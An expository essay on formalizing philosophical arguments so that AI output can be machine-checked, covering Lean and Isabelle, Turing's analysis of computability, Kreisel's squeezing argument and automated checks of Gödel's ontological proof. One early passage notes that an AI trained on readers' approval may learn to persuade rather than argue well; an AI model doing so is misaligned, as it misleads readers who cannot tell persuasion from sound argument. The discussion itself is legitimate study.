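# Formalizing philosophical questions so that AI contributions can be checked

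## What it means to check a philosophical contribution

Formalizing a philosophical claim or argument means rewriting it in a formal language with fixed rules that determine exactly what follows from what. Philosophers have done this on paper for over a century. AI systems can now produce philosophy in large quantities, and readers have to decide how far to rely on it. A number of academic philosophers already embrace AI in their research, as Dan Kaufman, a critic of the trend, observed in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). There is no agreed way to tell whether most philosophical writing is right, but there is an agreed way to check a proof, and a computer can do it.

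The question matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because alignment researchers have said they need philosophical answers. Wei Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) lists, among other problems, the standard debates in decision theory, the ethics of infinite universes and the nature of normativity. A reply to it adds the nature of agency and goal-directed behaviour. Roughly, researchers want to know how to decide, what to believe, what is good, and what an agent or a concept is. Agent foundations is mathematical research on several of these questions, done for the sake of alignment.

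In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks that a good future probably depends on getting consciousness, decision theory and the foundations of ethics right, but sees no need to settle them now, because people often make philosophical mistakes and still get by. Carlsmith worries more about cases like manipulation, where a very capable AI will have to judge which ways of influencing a person are acceptable, in situations too complicated to explain to that person.

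### No experiment and no answer key

A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but no experiment can show whether a large population of barely happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones. The usual substitute is to ask experts, but philosophers disagree. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog writes that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that philosophers are very far from converging on the hard ones. If a panel of philosophers graded an AI's essay on ethics, their grades would probably depend partly on what they already believed.

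*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end any debate, apart from a round or two in which people find and fix mistakes. A philosophical argument meets a counterargument, which meets another, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough. Dai compares this to an idealized computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer on the tape, but an onlooker never knows whether it has made its last edit.

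An older post of Dai's, *Morality Isn't Logical*, makes a related point about ethics. A verified proof in a consistent system rules out a proof of the opposite conclusion, but a moral argument gives no such guarantee. For all anyone knows, a person thinking hard about fairness is on a random walk, and their conclusion depends on the order in which they met the arguments. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), from the blog Philosophical Multicore, is more hopeful and predicts that new facts will dissolve most moral disagreements. It still concedes that there is no theory of what makes an argument for a moral position a good one. We know something about which arguments persuade people, but very little about when people are right to be persuaded. This is a particular problem for AI, because a system trained on readers' approval may learn to persuade rather than to argue well,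 and in philosophy readers have few ways of noticing the difference.

Two proposals try to get around the problem without proofs. Bentham's Bulldog describes a process in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if judges can recognize better philosophy than they could write. The researcher Carl Shulman proposes training several AIs with different habits of reasoning, seeing which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trusting that one on questions without them. This may fail if ethics depends on starting intuitions that aren't tested by forecasting. Even if these schemes succeed, readers would be trusting an author's record and would still have no way to check the particular argument on the page.

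### Proofs as the measurable part

A more modest proposal is to ask AI for proofs, the one kind of philosophy that people can already check. Several well-known results in ethics and decision theory are proofs that a few conditions, each attractive by itself, lead to a surprising conclusion or cannot all hold together. A proof that they cannot all hold is called an impossibility theorem. It shows that we must give up at least one of the conditions, but not which one. Many of these proofs are short by the standards of mathematics. It is harder to find conditions whose conflict tells us anything new, and an AI can try a great many combinations. Proofs are also more common in philosophy than one might expect. Thornley, who uses decision theory to design safer artificial agents, guesses that perhaps a tenth of analytic philosophy papers include some kind of proof.

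The idea predates the AI systems that might carry it out. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser described the general pattern in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI that he ran at the time. His main example was causality. For centuries philosophers argued about how anyone could learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could show it, or that nothing could. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others used graphs with arrows from causes to effects to show that observation alone is sometimes enough. Suppose that rain and use of the garden sprinkler are unrelated over a whole summer, but that on days when the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has nearly always been on. Then, given some assumptions about how causes show up in data, the wet lawn cannot be the cause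 of either. Engineers later wrote software that draws such inferences in seconds.

Muehlhauser placed the problems of building a beneficial AI at different stages between philosophy, mathematics and engineering. Solomonoff induction, a recipe for prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, had reached the mathematical stage. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, on which players who know that they reason alike should cooperate, had mostly reached it too. Muehlhauser warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. For example, some very sophisticated thinkers announced that Solomonoff induction solved the problem of induction, but they missed subtle reasons why it does not fully solve it.

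A commenter on *Morality Isn't Logical* thought ethics could also be formalized, and gave the Pythagoreans as a precedent. They reasoned loosely about numbers and split over whether irrational ones exist, but later mathematicians still made the subject exact. Dai replied that we can reasonably expect the correct decision theory to be fairly simple, which guides the search for it, whereas human values may not reduce to anything simple. Dai added that choosing a formal definition takes a different kind of reasoning from working with it afterwards. This seems right, and nobody knows how to check the reasoning used to choose the definition.

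In 2013 people had to supply both the definitions and the proofs. The present version of the proposal gives much of that work to machines. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. Few people could audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem fits on one line. If the proof is in a language that a computer can check, a human only has to make sure that the line states the intended theorem. After an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, Miranda added that informal expert review will not keep up with arguments of this kind. Miranda also sees no reason in principle why values, or even love, could not be expressed formally. That is a much bolder claim, and the Fermat example does not support it.

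### Proof assistants and kernels

The verifier here is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. Lean and Isabelle/HOL are two of the best known. Elkind (2022), in *Computer Verification for Historians of Philosophy*, explains such programs to readers who have never used one. The user enters an attempt at an argument, and the program verifies it or returns an error. Many proof assistants also contain tools that find the tedious steps automatically, and the check is the same whether a step came from a person, one of these tools or an AI. The program turns the argument into a proof object, a complete record of the reasoning, and passes it to the kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects each step.

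The kernel is easier to trust because it is small. If the checker were huge and complicated, readers would have to doubt it instead of the proof. The kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle/HOL, has about 700 lines of code, and the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, has about 14,000, while Elkind gives 50,000 for a typical iPhone application. Georges Gonthier and colleagues used Coq to check the odd order theorem, a deep result in algebra, with some 150,000 lines of proof script and about 13,000 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to read those lines to know that the steps follow. Lean has the same design. According to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's inner workings, users can also extract the finished proof in a form that they can verify without trusting the rest of the system.

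### One moral argument in Lean

Here is a short moral argument. Lying is wrong. Ann's answer to Ben was a lie. Therefore Ann's answer to Ben was wrong.

Predicate logic is the standard formal language for statements about every member of some group, or about at least one. Let x range over acts, let L(x) mean that x is a lie and W(x) that x is wrong, and let a stand for Ann's answer. The argument becomes:

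- Premise 1: ∀x (L(x) → W(x))
- Premise 2: L(a)
- Conclusion: W(a)

Premise 1 reads "for every act x, if x is a lie, then x is wrong". In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem anns_answer_was_wrong
    (Act : Type) (Lie Wrong : Act → Prop) (a : Act)
    (h1 : ∀ x : Act, Lie x → Wrong x)
    (h2 : Lie a) :
    Wrong a :=
  h1 a h2
```

The second line introduces the vocabulary. According to Lean's official tutorial, `Act → Prop` denotes a property of acts, which gives a proposition about an act when applied to it. The labels `h1` and `h2` mark the premises, and `Wrong a` is the conclusion. Everything through the conclusion is the formal statement, and the last line is the proof.

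Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So `h1` is a function that takes an act and a proof that this act is a lie, and returns a proof that the act is wrong. Applying `h1` to `a` gives a proof of `Lie a → Wrong a`, and applying that to `h2` gives a proof of `Wrong a`. The kernel works out what `h1 a h2` proves, checks that it matches the conclusion in the statement, and accepts the proof. The University of Nottingham course notes *Predicate logic* describe the same step working backward from the conclusion. A student who has to prove `Wrong a` applies `h1`, Lean puts `a` in place of `x`, and the student then has to prove `Lie a`. If `h2` were a proof that some other act was a lie, it would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

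The kernel has accepted a conditional. For any collection of things, any two properties, and any member of the collection, if everything with the first property has the second, and this member has the first, then this member has the second. The proof doesn't depend on what `Lie` means. If `Lie` were replaced with `Kind` throughout, the kernel would also accept the argument that Ann's answer was wrong because it was kind.

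Four separate questions apply to Ann's case and to any other formalized argument. One is whether the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. The kernel checks this, and for practical purposes its result is final.

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the original sentence meant. According to Lean's manual, a successful check is meaningful only to someone who believes the formal statement is faithful and trusts whoever wrote any imported libraries. In Ann's case there is room for doubt. Most people who say that lying is wrong would allow a lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, but `h1` allows no exceptions. We could let O(x) mean that a weightier reason favours x, and change the first premise to ∀x (L(x) ∧ ¬O(x) → W(x)). This is closer to what people mean, but it makes the argument invalid, because Ann's lie may have saved a life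 and not been wrong, in which case both premises are true and the conclusion is false. To get the conclusion back, the author has to add the premise ¬O(a), that no weightier reason favoured Ann's lie, which is probably what Ann and Ben would be arguing about.

Miranda says that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. The second claim is true for Fermat's Last Theorem. But in Ann's case the proof is three symbols long, and everything a philosopher might dispute is in the statement. How much work a kernel saves in philosophy depends on whether a given theorem is more like Fermat's or Ann's.

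Lean also cannot check whether the premises are ones we should accept. Kant held that one may not lie even to the murderer, and would have accepted `h1` as it stands, but most people would not. An author can even declare premises as axioms. Lean's manual requires only that an axiom be well formed, though it cautions that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the proofs built on them. Lean records which axioms each proof uses, so a reader can see the full list. Premises can also be inconsistent without seeming so. Suppose we add to Ann's original premises that an act which saves a life is never wrong, and that her answer saved a life. Each of the four sentences might pass in conversation, but together they imply that her answer was wrong and that it was not, and from a contradiction the kernel will accept a proof of anything. In an impossibility theorem, the author derives a contradiction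 on purpose to show that at least one premise is false, but the proof doesn't settle which one.

A result can pass all these checks and still not be relevant to the problem it was meant to help with. Suppose we formalized Ann's case to decide how an AI assistant should treat its users. The cases that trouble Carlsmith need not involve lying. An AI might foresee that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it is worded, and both wordings might be true. A theorem about lying would not help the AI choose between them.

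## Computability: a philosophical question that a definition settled

Much of the doubt in Ann's case was about what "lying is wrong" means. Logicians in the 1930s were similarly unsure what "effective procedure" meant, but within a few years most of them agreed on an exact definition, which is still accepted today.

An effective procedure is a method that a person can follow by rote, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the usual informal account. The method has finitely many exact instructions, and it produces the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person can in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity to do so. The last condition was the vague one, because nobody had said what counts as insight.

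The vagueness of the term "effective method" did no harm for a long time, because anyone who claimed to have such a method could write it down and readers could see that it was one. It became a problem when mathematicians looked for an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of predicate logic is provable, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. Some mathematicians suspected that no such method existed. To prove this, they had to make a claim about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of yet, so they needed to know exactly what counted as an effective method.

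### Turing's human computer

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person can do while computing a number, and left out details that make no difference to the computation.

Turing began with the paper a person calculates on, divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. Calculation sometimes uses both dimensions of the page, but one is always enough, so he replaced the page with a tape. He allowed only finitely many kinds of symbol, because among infinitely many, some would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. A footnote measures the difference between two symbols by how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The restriction matters little, since a string of existing symbols can always replace a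 new one.

The computer can take in at most B squares at once. Turing pointed out that we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same. To see more, the computer has to look again, and each newly observed square must lie within a fixed distance L of one just observed. A mathematician who jumps back many pages to Theorem 157767733443477 seems to break the second limit, but recognising the theorem takes many steps, because the mathematician has to compare the figures in its number one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

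The computer's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the computer's "state of mind". Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be too close to tell apart. He then split the work into steps so simple that each one changes at most one symbol or moves the computer's attention to nearby squares, and may also change the state of mind.

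It is a short way from here to a machine. Give it one internal configuration for each state of mind, let it scan B squares and move by up to L, and write a table that fixes what it does in each situation. A simpler machine that scans one square and moves one square at a time can do the same work in more steps. The simpler kind is what we now call a Turing machine. The first example in the paper prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever on a blank tape, with a gap after each figure:

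| Configuration | Action | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | print 0, move right | q2 |
| q2 | move right | q3 |
| q3 | print 1, move right | q4 |
| q4 | move right | q1 |

Turing also gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. Suppose the human computer never does more than one step at a sitting and forgets everything in between. They have to leave a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note and the tape together determine the rest of the computation, and both are strings of symbols.

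He used this definition to attack Hilbert's problem. For each machine he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. He had already proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0, so no machine can decide provability either. To apply this theorem about machines to Hilbert's question about methods, we need the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. This claim is known as the Church-Turing thesis, after Turing and Alonzo Church, who had published the same negative answer a few months earlier by a different route.

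### Why logicians accepted the definition

Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's. He identified the effectively calculable functions with the recursive functions, a class that Kurt Gödel had helped to define, and also with the λ-definable functions, whose values one can obtain by a certain process of repeated substitution. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that these two classes are the same, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly the functions in it. Emil Post independently developed an analysis very similar to Turing's. Every later attempt at an exact definition has picked out the same class.

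This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although it impressed many people. Equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong, and Georg Kreisel asked what ruled out a systematic error. Logicians had already seen one candidate fail. The primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923, seemed for a while as if they might include every calculable function, but in 1928 Ackermann described a function that isn't primitive recursive, though anyone can calculate it by rote.

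Gödel's change of mind suggests that Turing's analysis mattered more. Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Gödel regarded λ-definability as a "thoroughly unsatisfactory" definition of effective calculability. Kleene thought that Gödel accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. The two definitions cover the same functions, so Turing's account of a person working with pencil and paper must have been what persuaded him. Church conceded that Turing's definition had the more immediate intuitive appeal.

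The thesis is still not a theorem. Its converse is easy to prove, because a person can follow a Turing machine's table by rote, so whatever the machine computes is effectively calculable. The logician Elliott Mendelson said this proof was as clear as any he had seen in mathematics, even though it uses an informal notion. For the thesis itself, Turing proved only that, if his list covers everything essential to human computation, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can. He thought that arguments for the thesis were bound to be "appeals to intuition". In 1954 he described a closely related claim as "between a theorem and a definition", and thought propaganda suited it better than proof.

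Other logicians have tried to do better. Wilfried Sieg proposed four axioms for human computation. Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a kind of deduction, that first-order logic (the standard predicate logic) can express every such deduction, and that the Church-Turing thesis then follows from known theorems. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a proof from axioms about calculability convinces only readers who already accept that the axioms describe it correctly.

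### Carnap on replacing a concept

Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it as replacing an unclear concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, exact, fruitful (it helps us state laws or connects with established theories), and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

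Turing's definition does well on all of them. Numbers that people already knew how to calculate, such as π and e, are computable under it. A machine's table is exact and can be a few lines long. The definition was also fruitful. It settled Hilbert's problem and let Gödel extend his incompleteness theorem, which he had first proved for one particular system, to every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic. He could do this because a formal system is a mechanical procedure for producing formulas, and "mechanical" now had an exact meaning.

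Similarity doesn't require the old and new concepts to cover the same things. In Carnap's example, people used to count whales as fish, and biologists found it useful to stop. One old word can also need two replacements. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible principles about evidence together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two things that scientists mean by "E confirms H". They can mean that H is likely given E (P(H | E) is above some threshold), or that E makes H more likely than it was (P(H | E) > P(H)). The paradox came from combining principles about the first meaning with principles about the second.

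Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the original philosophical problem. Carnap replied that the original problem was often a product of loose language, and nothing is lost if it disappears. That may be true of confirmation, but it would have been a poor defence of Turing. Hilbert and Ackermann's question about methods that people can follow was a good one, and a proof about something else would have left it unanswered. For computability, we need to know that the old and new concepts cover the same cases, and Carnap's criteria can't establish that.

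### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel showed that one can sometimes prove that a formal definition matches an informal concept. His example, in *Informal rigour and completeness proofs* (1967), was logical validity. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), philosophers still use his argument in debates about what follows from what.

Informally, a sentence is valid if its form makes it true, whatever its non-logical words mean. An example is "If everything that is L is W, and a is L, then a is W." Formally, a sentence is valid if it is true in every model, where a model is a set of things together with an interpretation of the names and predicates. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets, so a sentence might be true in every model but false when we use it to talk about all sets. It would then be formally valid but not valid in the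 informal sense.

*From foundations to applications* (2026) lays out Kreisel's argument that this can't happen. It has three premises, which hold for every sentence φ of first-order logic:

1. If the rules of first-order logic allow us to derive φ, then φ is informally valid.
2. If φ is informally valid, then φ is true in every model.
3. If φ is true in every model, then the rules allow us to derive φ.

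We can support premise 1 by checking that each rule never leads from truth to falsehood, however we interpret the words. Premise 2 holds because a model in which φ is false would be an interpretation that makes φ false. Premise 3 is Gödel's completeness theorem. If a sentence is true in every model, then it is derivable (premise 3) and therefore informally valid (premise 1). Premise 2 gives the converse. If D, V and M are the sets of derivable, informally valid and formally valid sentences, then D ⊆ V ⊆ M ⊆ D, so the three sets are equal.

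This result does not require a definition of informal validity. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange quoted in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Chow objected that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematics, because someone still has to affirm how the informal concept relates to the exact ones. Chow is right, but premises 1 and 2 are much easier to accept than a bare assertion that validity is truth in every model. The mathematical premise is the completeness theorem, which is false if the only sets are computable ones. Anyone who accepts Kreisel's argument must therefore also accept that non-computable sets exist, as *From foundations to applications* points out. The argument does not work for second-order logic, which also generalises over properties, because second-order logic has no completeness theorem on its standard interpretation.

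We can arrange Turing's argument in the same way. First, a person can compute by rote whatever a Turing machine can. Second, a person with the limits Turing described can compute whatever any person can compute by rote. Third, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person with those limits can. Mendelson's easy proof establishes the first claim and Turing's theorem establishes the third, so someone who doubts the thesis has to doubt the second.

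### Objections about minds, concepts and machines

Gödel did come to doubt it, writing in 1972 that Turing had disregarded the fact that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. One can reply that a person who gains new insight halfway through is no longer working by rote. This seems right to me as a reading of "effective", but it means the limits come partly from what we mean by a rote method and not only from facts about people.

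Other critics have thought that the thesis was a choice presented as a discovery. Post complained that Church, by calling his proposal a definition, hid a hypothesis that needed continual verification. Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word that we understand well enough in most cases but not in borderline ones such as tomatoes. Mathematicians need to be able to decide whether any proposed method is systematic, and ordinary usage doesn't settle every case.

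Doyle suggests in *What is Church's Thesis?* that we count settling into equilibrium as an elementary effective operation, because physical systems do it easily and without thought. Some functions that no Turing machine computes might then be effective. Doyle says that he is changing the accepted definition, so his proposal doesn't refute Turing's account of what a person can do on paper.

Church's thesis is about what people can calculate by rote, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about physics. John Searle wrote that, given the thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. It doesn't follow, because a physical system might do something that no person could. Imagine a machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two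 moments. To find out whether a Turing machine ever halts, it writes 0, runs through the Turing machine's steps, and changes the 0 to 1 if the Turing machine halts. No Turing machine can answer this question in every case.

Nobody expects to build that machine, but István Németi and colleagues have described one that uses the way gravity slows time to similar effect, and they say it is consistent with accepted physics. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, proved in 1980 that no device satisfying four physical principles can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, but Németi's device does not satisfy all four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

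### Tests for other definitions

Several things helped Turing that other attempts to formalize a concept may lack. They suggest some questions to ask of any proposed definition:

- Did people already agree on enough clear cases for the definition to fail? Ackermann's function could sink a rival definition because everyone could see that it was calculable.
- Have people who started from different ideas ended up with the same concept?
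- Does the definition come with an argument about the thing itself, whose assumptions we can doubt one at a time?
- Can we bound the informal concept on both sides and prove that the bounds meet?
- What question was the definition meant to answer, and is anyone now using it to answer a different one?

Feasible computation, or computation that one could carry out in practice, is a good test case for formalization. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) call the Church-Turing thesis a rare and unusually successful explication and ask whether feasibility has one too. The standard candidate is polynomial time, which counts a problem as feasible if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is encouraging that mostly the same problems qualify under different reasonable models of computation.

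Even cases of feasible computation that seem clear can be disputed. Most people would call it feasible to compute the nth Fibonacci number, since we just keep adding the last two. But if n has 100 binary digits, the answer has more than 10²⁹ binary digits, too many for anyone to write down. Specialists in property testing, who look for algorithms that examine only a small part of the input, count even reading all of it as infeasible. Ladha and colleagues conclude that what counts as feasible varies with the context, and that any exact definition will make one use of the word more precise but fit others less well.

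## Gödel on God and Gewirth on rights: two arguments checked line by line

Turing had to make one vague term exact, but a philosophical argument usually has several. Many also depend on words such as "necessarily" and "ought". The predicate logic used in Ann's case has no symbols for these. Since 2013, the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues have put several such arguments into proof assistants, including Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists and Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Both men tried to reach a far-reaching conclusion by reasoning alone, so a reader has only the premises and steps to check.

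### Necessity inside Isabelle/HOL

Modal logic adds two operators to ordinary logic, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". "Ann is in Paris" and "2 + 2 = 4" may both be true, but only the second is necessarily true, so knowing that p is true doesn't tell us whether □p is. The HOL in Isabelle/HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as things but has no □.

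Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson got round this with possible worlds, the usual way of interpreting modal logic. Some worlds are accessible from a given world, meaning that they count as possible from there. □p is true at a world if p is true at every accessible world, and ◇p is true if p is true at one or more of them. Higher-order logic can express all of this. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, show how. The user treats a proposition as a function that takes a world and returns true or false, and then □ is just a definition. If R(w, v) means that v is accessible from w:

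(□p)(w) = ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

"And", "not" and the rest get similar definitions, and a sentence is valid if it is true at every world. Once the program unfolds the definitions, a modal argument is an ordinary statement about worlds, and any prover for higher-order logic can work on it. The user chooses a particular modal logic by adding conditions on R. Adding none gives the basic logic K, and requiring accessibility to run both ways gives KB. S5, the logic usually associated with Gödel's argument, also requires that every world be accessible from itself and that any world accessible in two steps be accessible in one.

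This translation could have introduced errors. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, sketch a proof that a modal formula is valid exactly when its translation is. The translation's faithfulness is therefore a mathematical question, but the theorem doesn't cover the earlier step from Gödel's ideas to modal formulas.

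### Gödel's premises

In the eleventh century Anselm argued that a being than which nothing greater can be conceived must exist, because existing would make it greater. Leibniz objected that Anselm had assumed such a being is possible. Gödel wanted to prove the possibility too. In spring 1970 he showed the logician Dana Scott, in confidence, a brief sketch of his argument. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) report in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Scott soon discussed a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission, and is still embarrassed about it. A fuller manuscript was later found among Gödel's papers, and the two versions differ by a clause that proved very important.

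The table gives Scott's version as it appears in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2013). P(φ) means that φ is a positive property, and ¬φ is the property of lacking φ.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive | ∀φ [P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ)] |
| A2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | ∀φ ∀ψ [(P(φ) ∧ □∀x [φ(x) → ψ(x)]) → P(ψ)] |
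| D1 | A God-like being has every positive property | G(x) ↔ ∀φ [P(φ) → φ(x)] |
| A3 | Being God-like is positive | P(G) |
| A4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | ∀φ [P(φ) → □P(φ)] |
| D2 | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies all of x's properties | φ ess. x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))) |
| D3 | x exists necessarily if every essence of x necessarily has an instance | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ [φ ess. x → □∃y φ(y)] |
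| A5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |

The proof first shows that, for any positive property, something could have it. Suppose φ were positive but nothing at any accessible world had it. Then "everything with φ lacks φ" would be true at all those worlds, because nothing would be a counterexample. By A2, lacking φ would also be positive, which A1 rules out. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

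Next, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. If such a being has a property ψ, then ψ is positive, because otherwise lacking ψ would be positive and the being would lack ψ. By A4, ψ is then positive at every accessible world, so whatever is God-like there has ψ.

For any world w, we know that a God-like being exists at some world v accessible from w. That being has all positive properties, including necessary existence, so its essence has an instance at every world accessible from v. If accessibility runs both ways, w is one of those worlds, so it contains a God-like being. Since w could be any world, every world contains one.

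### What the provers confirmed

Nitpick, a program that looks for models, found one in which all of Scott's premises are true, so they are consistent. Two automatic provers, LEO-II and Satallax, then proved the theorems. They could prove the conclusion from the intermediate results in a fraction of a second, but neither could prove it directly from the axioms. The proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq also checked the steps.

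The last step of the proof uses only the assumption that accessibility runs both ways, so KB is enough. Several philosophers had criticised Gödel for relying on S5, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call this criticism "provably pointless". That is a little too strong, because KB still contains the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible, and a critic of S5 may have been objecting to that principle. In K and S4, where accessibility need not run both ways, Nitpick found models in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, so a critic can target the assumption that accessibility runs both ways.

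The provers also confirmed an objection that Jordan Howard Sobel made in 1987. Gödel's premises imply that every truth is a necessary truth, which is called modal collapse. Suppose it is raining at some world. A God-like being exists there, and one of its properties is being such that it is raining. Since being God-like is its essence, any God-like being at an accessible world is also such that it is raining. Every accessible world contains a God-like being, so it is raining at all of them. The same argument applies to any other truth, including truths about what people decide to say.

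Most people take the collapse as a reason to reject one of the premises, and some have read it as an argument against free will. But *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) cites a paper by Kovač arguing that Gödel may have intended the collapse. A prover can show that anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the collapse, but it can't settle whether Gödel intended it or whether it is acceptable.

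### The clause Gödel left out

In his manuscript, Gödel defined an essence of x as a property that necessarily implies all of x's properties, but he did not require x to have that property. Commentators had taken this omission for a slip, and Scott's version adds the requirement. Without it, the premises contradict each other.

1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as not being identical to itself. It necessarily implies every property, because nothing could ever be a counterexample. By Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
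2. If something exists necessarily, then each of its essences has an instance at every accessible world. So at every accessible world, something is not identical to itself. This is impossible, unless no worlds are accessible at all.
3. Necessary existence is positive (A5), and something could have any given positive property. So at some accessible world v, something exists necessarily.
4. Necessary existence is positive at v too, so by the same reasoning some world is accessible from v. By step 2, something at that world is not identical to itself, which is a contradiction.

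The derivation uses A2, A5, the definitions of essence and necessary existence, and the half of A1 that rules out a property and its negation both being positive. It doesn't involve God, and it needs no conditions on the accessibility relation, so switching to a weaker modal logic doesn't help.

LEO-II found the contradiction in 2013, and in the published experiments it took about seven and a half seconds. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the prover found the impossible property by blind guessing, trying it as a value for one of the variables. People had been discussing the argument since the early 1970s without noticing the contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that understanding the machine's refutation took much longer than producing it.

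This is a philosophical discovery made by a machine, and a person can now check it in a few minutes. It did only limited damage to the argument, because most of the discussion had been about versions that include the clause. Benzmüller and Scott also examine a second repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes what it means for one property to imply another, so that an empty property no longer implies every property.

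### Two ways to avoid the collapse

Scott's clause removes the contradiction but not the modal collapse. To avoid the collapse, C. Anthony Anderson gave up half of A1, keeping the claim that a property and its negation are never both positive but dropping the claim that one of them always is. This seems sensible, since neither having red hair nor lacking it looks like a positive property. To make the argument valid again, Anderson changed two definitions. A being is now God-like if the properties it has necessarily are exactly the positive ones, and an essence has to imply only the properties that its bearer has necessarily. An essence therefore no longer has to imply the property of being such that it is raining, so the proof of the collapse fails. However, there may now be several God-like beings, which differ in properties that are neither positive nor the negation of a positive one.

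Melvin Fitting left the premises almost unchanged but reinterpreted "property" so that only a property the same individuals have at every world can be positive. The collapse proof then fails because such a property can't depend on whether it is raining in a given world. But ordinary virtues don't fit this reading well. Kirchner and colleagues point out that if honesty were positive in this sense, it would be inconceivable for an honest person not to have been honest.

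The computer confirmed that both repaired arguments are valid and that neither implies the collapse. In *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019) also found that the two repairs are closely related, though they look quite different. In both, the positive properties form a mathematical structure called an ultrafilter only if we first fix each property's instances across worlds, whereas in Scott's version they form one either way.

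None of this gives us a reason to accept the premises. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller 2026) includes a theorem that a being with every non-positive property necessarily exists. The theorem's premises are Scott's with "positive" negated, and its proof has the same shape. Lean's kernel accepts both arguments, as it accepted Ann's argument with `Kind` in place of `Lie`. To prefer Gödel's, we need to know what "positive" means and why the axioms are true of it, and Gödel said little about either.

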